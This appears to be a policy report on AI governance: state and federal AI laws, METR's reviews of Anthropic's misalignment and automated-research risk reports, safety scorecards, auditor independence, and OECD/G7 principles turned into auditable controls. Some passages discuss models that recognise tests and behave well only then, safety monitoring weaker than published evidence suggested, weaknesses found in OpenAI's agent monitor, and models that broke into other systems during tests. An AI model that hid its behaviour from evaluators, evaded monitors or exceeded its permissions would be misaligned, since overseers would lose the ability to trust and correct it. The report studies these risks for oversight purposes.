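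One objection is that a document written as optional advice has no clear test of compliance. In Texas, for example, a carefully run company can't be sure that its defence will hold, and a careless company can pick the easy actions and argue that it did enough. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by naming the actions that count towards compliance, or by requiring a written reason for each omission. It could also refer to ISO/IEC 42001, which at least contains requirements, although a company can meet them and still release a dangerous model.

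The other objection is that these references let outside bodies change the law. NIST can change the Texas defence by publishing a new profile, and the White House has already told it to remove some subjects from the AI RMF. If the profile's entry on harmful bias were also removed, a company accused of deliberate discrimination in Texas could rely on a profile that doesn't cover bias, even though the Texas legislature never voted for that change. NIST could also add demanding new actions, and companies would have no transition period to adopt them. If a law referred to ISO's standards, private committees would have this power. A legislature can refer to one dated version instead, but then it gives up the quick updates that made the reference attractive.

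California has a partial solution for incident reports, which developers must normally file with the state within 15 days. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead. Once it does, failing to meet the document's standards violates state law, even if the document is only voluntary federal guidance. If the federal government weakens the document too far, the office must withdraw the designation. This approach works because reporting deadlines are much easier to compare than advice on red-teaming.

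Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the rest of SB 53 is too hard to update. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes. The group wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards through a formal process. This would answer both objections better than a reference to voluntary guidance, since companies would know what they had to do and a public authority would be responsible for it. It would also be slower, and the agencies would need enough experts to write good rules.

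### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025 but did not pass it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws and named Colorado's, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has also joined xAI's suit against the original Colorado law. xAI argued that the law was unconstitutional and may extend its challenge to the replacement.

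A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced the draft as of December 2026. California lawmakers have introduced new bills that could conflict with it, including some on independent oversight of developers.

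The draft would probably affect the three laws on frontier developers most, since they deal with how companies build and test models. Colorado's replacement law seems less likely to be affected because it concerns decisions about consumers. The effect on Texas's law is harder to predict because its prohibitions cover both developing and deploying AI. Under one of its own clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom, when he signed SB 53, said California would need to align its rules with any national standards that matched or exceeded its protections. If Congress overrode the law without replacing it, California could no longer penalise developers for breaking the promises in their published frameworks.

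## An outside review of a developer's risk report: METR and Anthropic

State laws and the EU Code both depend heavily on what developers write about their own risks. Outsiders need to see the evidence behind these accounts to judge whether they are right. The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In October 2026, METR agreed with the company that one kind of risk was low, but found the company's evidence inadequate.

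### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic released the 186-page report in August 2026. It covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns models that existed on 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from their misalignment as low. The cybersecurity blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's previous rating was "very low".

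Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. Six of them form three lines of evidence:

- Capabilities. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
- Alignment. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It considers it very unlikely that the models have severe misalignment it has missed and that affects their behaviour everywhere. It also expects little harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations.
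- Safeguards. If a model did attempt something catastrophic, monitoring and other barriers would probably stop it. Anthropic is less sure of this if the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive, where it calls success only "somewhat likely".

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough ways things could go wrong, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building a misaligned model.

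The three lines of evidence combine roughly by multiplication. For a catastrophe to happen, a model must be misaligned, be able to cause one, and get past the safeguards. With invented probabilities of 5%, 2% and 50%, the risk is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If a successor has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1.25%, or 25 times as much, even if its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. The real increase could be larger, since a more capable model would probably also be better at getting past the safeguards.

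The claim about pervasive misalignment has a similar structure. Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It concludes from each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely". This reasoning is sound only if the four don't share a weakness. But a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could make both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models misleading. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

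### METR's verdict

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made minor changes but kept all its conclusions.

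METR gave the three lines of evidence very different weight:

- Capabilities mattered most. METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough.
- On alignment, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
- METR's agreement did not rest mainly on the safeguards either. Some unpublished examples made the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

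Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the existing methods would detect a higher risk, so their verdict is reliable only for a short time. In the multiplication above, they relied mostly on the 2%, the figure most likely to rise with the next model. The verdict does not cover the newer models Anthropic has released since July.

METR had accepted a conclusion while rejecting the case for it before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier claim by Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised its size, framing and questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company if it had only the report to go on, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic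 planned to revise the report, which is a modest but concrete benefit of having someone outside the company read the argument closely. METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes.

### What the unpublished material changed

In the October review, the private examples lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring. If METR is right, someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

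Another difference concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

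The private evidence also affected METR's conclusions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Redactions don't always make this much difference. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

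Access to a company's documents has limits, because the company can be wrong about its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, a filter for chemical and biological requests, had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. Reviewers could not have learned of the gap from Anthropic's earlier reports and would have had to test the filter to find it.

### More access, but less published evidence

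METR's access to Anthropic has varied between reviews. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) did similar work on Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring.

| Review | What METR had | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025, on sabotage | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers, interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
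| METR, March 2026, on sabotage | Five redacted passages, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that it was very low, but called several subclaims weak |
| METR, May 2026, on automated research | Some non-public material | Agreed that it was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026, on misalignment | The internal report only | Agreed that it was low, but found the evidence far from adequate |
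| METR, November 2026, on automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that it was low, but thought a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating all five times. The ratings may have been right, since no catastrophe has followed. But a reviewer that depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to avoid open disagreement. METR's published criticism makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

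Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team has six people, who have company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic can still make redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely and had the right to disclose that there were redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

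According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main benchmark measure, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. That range runs from a barely noticeable acceleration to nearly three years of progress in one. METR's choice of "about two" therefore depended on judgement and on other evidence, much of which the public can't see.

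Anthropic also influenced the review's scope. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities work and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

### Scorecards from public documents

Most outsiders have no private access, so they grade companies on what is public. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in its summer edition, covers nine companies. Reviewers grade them on 37 indicators in six domains, using the American school scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0), and take account of whether a company answered the institute's survey. These are the overall results and three of the six domains:

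| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
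| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

All nine companies did better on sharing information than on existential safety, the domain covering the most extreme risks. Four of the eight companies also in the previous edition got a lower overall grade, and only Meta got a higher one.

Scorecards like this are good at comparing companies and catching broken or abandoned promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. METR's review of a single company's report would not have shown this industry-wide pattern.

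But the grades measure both safety work and willingness to publish it. The Future of Life Institute finds it ironic that Mistral, the top European AI company, came last even though Europe leads in regulation. Mistral has signed the EU Code, which lets it keep much of its safety framework from the public. Its F may reflect poor safety work, confidential work or both, and the index doesn't show which. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

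The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford, measures only disclosure. Its researchers check 100 indicators, such as whether a developer describes its training data, computing power and how people use its models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also records the decline, which reversed the previous year's improvement. A company can earn a point by disclosing a bad practice, so a company with a high score gives outsiders more information about its models but may still have unsafe ones.

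Neither index could have uncovered the problem with Anthropic's monitoring, because the relevant examples weren't public. Scorecards are still useful for companies that give outside reviewers no access, including several of the lowest-ranked, because a low grade is often the only outside assessment available.

### Levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors examine a company's systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify its claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. METR's October review would be near the bottom of any such scale, since METR read one document written by the company. The eleven-week assessment would rank higher, but not at the top, because the company could drop a planned check, which presumably wouldn't be possible at the highest level.

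Deeper access also lets auditors test safeguards rather than only read about them. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found some. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affect its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

Demand for outside reviews is growing. Illinois now requires independent audits, the EU Code calls for external evaluation, and Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. More audits won't help much if the auditors depend on the companies or don't know what to check.

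### Who pays and who chooses

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It does accept free tokens, meaning free use of the company's models, and in the autumn assessment it used them mostly for data analysis. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points out that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, and that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. He also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The money came from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving also helped pay for the Berkeley profile.

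An indirect link through a grant-maker is weaker than a fee from the company, and Gyges has no evidence that the link changed any of METR's findings. His objection about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

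Financial auditing offers a partial solution. A listed American company pays its own auditor, but the law requires independent directors, rather than managers, to choose it. Auditors can't own shares in a client, and a public board inspects the larger audit firms. AI developers could adopt the rule on shares immediately, and Anthropic already says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Setting up a public body to inspect AI auditors would take longer.

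A stronger option is for developers to pay into a common fund and for someone else to assign the auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The result is encouraging, but the repeat measurements would be hard to copy for AI, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is misaligned, which is harder to check than a chimney's emissions.

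### Secrets, staff and the missing pass mark

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but Anthropic decides which evidence they cover. A neutral party that rules on disputed redactions would reduce this problem, provided it had enough expertise to judge which information is really sensitive.

There are also few people who can do this work. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic. The autumn assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to other organisations, which should ease the shortage. The shortage creates a further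 conflict of interest, because auditors and developers want to hire the same people. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

The hardest problem is that nobody has agreed what a company must show to pass. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good result on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on it.

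Financial auditors can keep a client's secrets and publish a short opinion because readers know which accounting rules they applied. METR's readers have no such rules, so they need to see more of the evidence, which makes redactions especially damaging. Cotra wants that evidence published because researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine. In the meantime, auditors could give firm answers to narrower questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised or whether a test environment had no connection to the internet.

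## How the OECD and G7 principles become controls

Governments agreed on broad principles for AI years ago, but outside reviewers still have no agreed rules for deciding whether a developer has shown that its model is safe enough. Standards writers have tried to turn the principles into steps that a company can carry out and an auditor can check, which requires making choices that the principles don't settle.

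### The OECD principles and the G7 code

The OECD's members adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Five of the principles are for the people and organisations that build or use AI:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
3. transparency and explainability
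4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

The OECD also has five recommendations for governments, such as investing in research. Some non-member countries, including Brazil, have signed up too. The principles are not legally binding.

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. On 30 October that year, its leaders published eleven guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI and a code of conduct that restates the principles as actions and adds detail to each. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the code builds on the OECD principles.

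The code is more specific than the OECD principles, especially on safety. Under its first action, developers test their models, partly by red-teaming, for risks such as self-replication and help with weapons. Other actions concern incident reports, security, watermarks and international standards. The ninth action encourages developers to work on the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis.

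### What companies have reported

The G7 published the code without a way to find out who was following it. In 2024 it asked the OECD to develop one (*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). The OECD piloted a questionnaire and launched the final version on 7 February 2025 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page).

An organisation answers questions about its practices and attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes them in full. It stresses that listing is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD adds that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. The scheme is therefore public self-assessment. Publication still has some value, because a company's staff and competitors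 can challenge its answers if it describes a test it never ran.

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of them in *How are AI developers managing risks?*. The companies that reported included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its summary of the findings, the OECD (2025) said many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure. If one company described its red team and another didn't, a reader couldn't tell whether the second had no red team or had just written a shorter answer.

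Version 2.0, from May 2026, partly fixes this by combining tick-boxes with written descriptions. It also separates model developers from application developers and deployers. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. Anthropic and Google were not on the list, though they could have reported without pledging. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

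The results on AI agents are the most informative so far. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, memory and connections to other software. Madkour and colleagues recommended this broader assessment in the Berkeley profile for agents. Some of the other 18 may do it without reporting it. The OECD also counts each organisation equally, so its figures are a poor guide to what the few developers of the most capable models do.

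### Accountability, from principle to evidence

The table follows two of the OECD's aims, accountability and fairness, through the later documents. The last row gives examples of evidence an auditor could reasonably request.

| Level | Accountability | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principle | Those involved answer for the proper functioning of AI systems, according to their roles and the context | They respect non-discrimination, equality, diversity and fairness, among other values |
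| G7 code | Action 5: adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management | No separate action; harmful bias comes up under risk assessment (Action 1) and data quality (Action 11) |
| AI RMF | Govern 2.1 and 2.3: document roles; executives take responsibility for decisions about risk | Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results |
| Berkeley profile | Whoever can assess or manage a risk takes it on | Ask how biased data or unfair decisions could affect people; look for the same bias across many products |
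| Evidence | A dated release decision, the name of the person who made it, and the test results that person had seen | Results for each group, the measure of fairness used, and the reasons for choosing it |

Suppose a developer releases a coding agent that deletes several customers' files. An auditor asks who approved the release. The developer produces a policy that assigns release decisions to the chief product officer, along with her signed approval. The records also show that she received a 90-page red-team report two hours before she signed.

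The developer has probably met NIST's Govern 2.3, under which executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks". The auditor may doubt that anyone could assess 90 pages in two hours, but NIST doesn't specify how much an executive must understand, and this is the first judgement the principle leaves open.

The second is how to divide responsibility. The OECD defines "AI actors" as everyone who plays an active role in an AI system's life, including the individuals who operate it. In the example, this covers the developer, the customers who gave the agent permission to delete files, and the employees who ran it. The OECD would hold each accountable according to its role, but it doesn't specify how much responsibility each has. The Berkeley rule is more useful because it assigns a task to whoever is able to do it. But under that rule, both the developer and the customers could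 have been responsible for testing the deletion feature.

The third judgement concerns the consequences of accountability. In ordinary speech, an accountable person has to answer to someone and may face consequences. Neither the OECD principle nor the G7 action specifies who may demand an answer, or whether a developer's customers should get compensation. In Govern 2.1, the principle mostly concerns clear records of who does what. It helps that an auditor can check those records, but keeping them well doesn't mean a developer owes its customers anything.

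### Fairness, from principle to evidence

Fairness is harder to turn into a control because its definitions can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose model to shortlist job applicants from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 450 | 270 |
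| Unqualified applicants on the shortlist | 50 | 70 |
| Share of applicants on the shortlist | 50% | 34% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 90% | 79% |

By one definition the model is fair, since in both groups it shortlists 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. A second definition compares the overall shortlisting rates, which are 50% for group A and 34% for group B. Their ratio is 0.68, outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that Raman and colleagues associate with little disparity. A third definition requires shortlisted applicants from both groups to be equally likely to be qualified. The model doesn't meet it, because 90% of the shortlisted applicants from group A are qualified but only 79% of those from group B.

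Better software won't remove this conflict unless it makes no mistakes. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *s* the share of qualified applicants the model shortlists, *f* the share of unqualified applicants it shortlists, and *v* the share of the shortlist that is qualified. Then

*f* = *s* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

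If *s* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *v* must differ too. The employer could instead raise the ratio to 0.8 by shortlisting 60 more people from group B. But only 30 qualified applicants from that group are left, so at least 30 of the additions would be unqualified, and *f* for group B would rise from 10% to at least 14%.

Someone therefore has to choose which kind of unfairness matters most. The OECD principle does not specify which, and the G7 code has no separate action for fairness. Under Measure 2.11, a developer evaluates and documents fairness using a metric it chooses. An auditor could confirm that the developer chose its metric before seeing the results, tested enough people in each group and wrote down its reasons. But if the developer picked equal error rates and the auditor would have preferred equal shortlisting rates, the auditor has no grounds for a finding.

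The facts can also be in doubt. If the employer used old performance reviews to decide who was "qualified", and the managers who wrote them were biased, the 500 and the 300 are wrong and so is every figure based on them.

The developer of a general-purpose model may also know nothing about the employer. It can run a generic test, such as giving the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. The model in the example could pass that test and still produce the 0.68, because it treats equally qualified people the same but the two groups differ in how many applicants are qualified. The Berkeley questions would at least prompt the developer to think about hiring in advance and warn its customers.

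### Why a match in a crosswalk doesn't mean equal demands

Companies usually use crosswalks, or matching tables, rather than trace each principle through the documents in this way. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists about a dozen for the AI RMF. The contributors include government bodies in Japan, Korea and Singapore, as well as Microsoft, which supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's staff check each submission against a few rules, one of which requires it to reflect the AI RMF accurately. No rule requires it to reflect the other document accurately. NIST also warns that a listing doesn't imply that either document comprehensively covers the other.

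Two matched items concern the same subject but may require different work. For example, a crosswalk could reasonably match Measure 1.3 of the AI RMF, on independent assessment, with external evaluation in the EU Code. A company that hires independent outsiders to satisfy the Code will also satisfy Measure 1.3. But NIST also accepts assessment by colleagues from another team, which would not satisfy the Code.

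Errors grow when companies link crosswalks. One crosswalk could plausibly match the internal audit that ISO/IEC 42001 requires to Measure 1.3, and another could match Measure 1.3 to the Code's external evaluation. Someone who followed both would wrongly conclude that an internal audit counts as an external evaluation.

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French group, compared the questions in the OECD's reporting scheme with the EU AI Act and its Code. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions refer to something the EU rules also cover, and 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partly. *Bridging frameworks* is right that a company can reuse its EU evidence in an OECD report, but a company that started with the OECD report would still have much of the EU work to do.

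Crosswalks also go out of date. In January 2023 NIST published one that related the AI RMF to the OECD principles and the proposed EU AI Act. The OECD has since revised its principles, and the EU adopted the Act with a chapter on general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked. A revised AI RMF would require further changes to every crosswalk that uses it.

### The instruction to remove three subjects

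On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 recommendations. One was that NIST should revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as NIST (2026) quotes it in a slide presentation. The three subjects overlap with three of the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile:

| Subject to remove | Related risk in the profile | What else that risk covers |
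|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Information integrity | Deliberate disinformation |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse performance for some groups, and outputs that are too much alike |
| Climate change | Environmental impacts | The energy that training and use consume |

Confabulation is a borderline case, since a model's false statements can misinform people even when nobody intended it.

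How much NIST has to remove depends on how it reads the instruction. On a narrow reading, it would delete only certain words, and the executive summary of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) might need few changes. The summary refers to inequitable outcomes, sustainability and harm to the planet, but doesn't mention climate change or misinformation by name. On a broad reading, NIST would also remove the related risks, including Measure 2.11 on fairness and Measure 2.12 on environmental impact.

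The instruction may also affect the Generative AI Profile. It refers only to the AI RMF, but the profile is officially a companion to the AI RMF and uses its codes. About a third of the profile's 212 actions are tagged for information integrity, so a broad reading would affect a large part of the document. Deletions in the AI RMF alone could also affect the profile. The category Govern 3 opens with "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", but it also contains Govern 3.2, which covers human oversight of AI. The profile's action on independent evaluations, GV-3.2-001, depends on that subcategory. If NIST deleted the whole category instead of rewording its heading, that action would lose its place in the framework, even though the reason for the deletion had nothing to do with evaluations.

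NIST doesn't appear to have released a revised AI RMF yet, more than sixteen months after the instruction. Its pages still carry the 2023 text, under a notice that a revised version "is in progress". In March 2026 NIST listed the revised framework among its future work, and in June it still offered the Generative AI Profile on its website and said the AI RMF was under revision. Until a new version appears, companies that use the framework are using all of the original.

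NIST responded much faster to a different instruction about wording. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents other than laws. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that agencies don't have to rewrite older documents. NIST had changed the heading of its topic page by the next day, though the AI RMF kept its name. Other agencies have been slower. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reports that some still write "AI". The change doesn't alter what anyone must do, but it makes documents harder to compare, because "SI system" in a federal document may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

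### Value choices in a technical document

The government justified the 2025 instruction mainly on grounds of free speech and neutrality. According to Andrews in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the plan says AI sold to the government should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, replied that the government should not act "as a Ministry of AI Truth". He saw no reason to weaken the framework by removing "some of the real risks that AI poses".

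The government's argument is strongest on misinformation. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, and a company that wants to please a federal agency might make its model refuse lawful opinions. The OECD's members addressed the same danger in 2024, when they added misinformation to their principles and said that efforts against it should respect freedom of expression. NIST could keep the subject and add a similar safeguard.

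The argument is weaker on the other two subjects. Someone who opposes diversity programmes can still want to know whether a model overlooks more of the qualified applicants from one group than from another. Concern for free speech also doesn't explain why NIST should drop climate change, and a training run's electricity use can be measured whatever one thinks of climate policy.

The instruction also conflicts with other commitments. The United States backed the OECD principles and the G7 code, which together cover misinformation, bias and the climate crisis. NIST says it will keep the AI RMF aligned with international standards and guidelines. An American company that reports to the OECD could therefore face questions about subjects that the US framework no longer mentions.

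The AI RMF already reflected value choices before politicians interfered, because NIST had decided that diversity, fairness and the environment belonged in it. NIST made those choices more openly than the White House made the three deletions. It developed the text over 18 months with more than 240 organisations and published the feedback it received, whereas the White House decided on the deletions before any redrafting began. An open process lets critics object and makes the result easier to defend, but it can't make a choice about values neutral. It can also favour organisations that can afford to send people to workshops.

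Some value judgments attract little attention because they look like technical caution. In 2024 NIST left risks it considered speculative out of the Generative AI Profile, including the risk that models evade their developers' control. The amount of evidence was a technical question, but deciding whether to wait for more meant weighing the harm of omitting a real risk against the burden of guarding against one that never materialised. Two years later, several developers' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.
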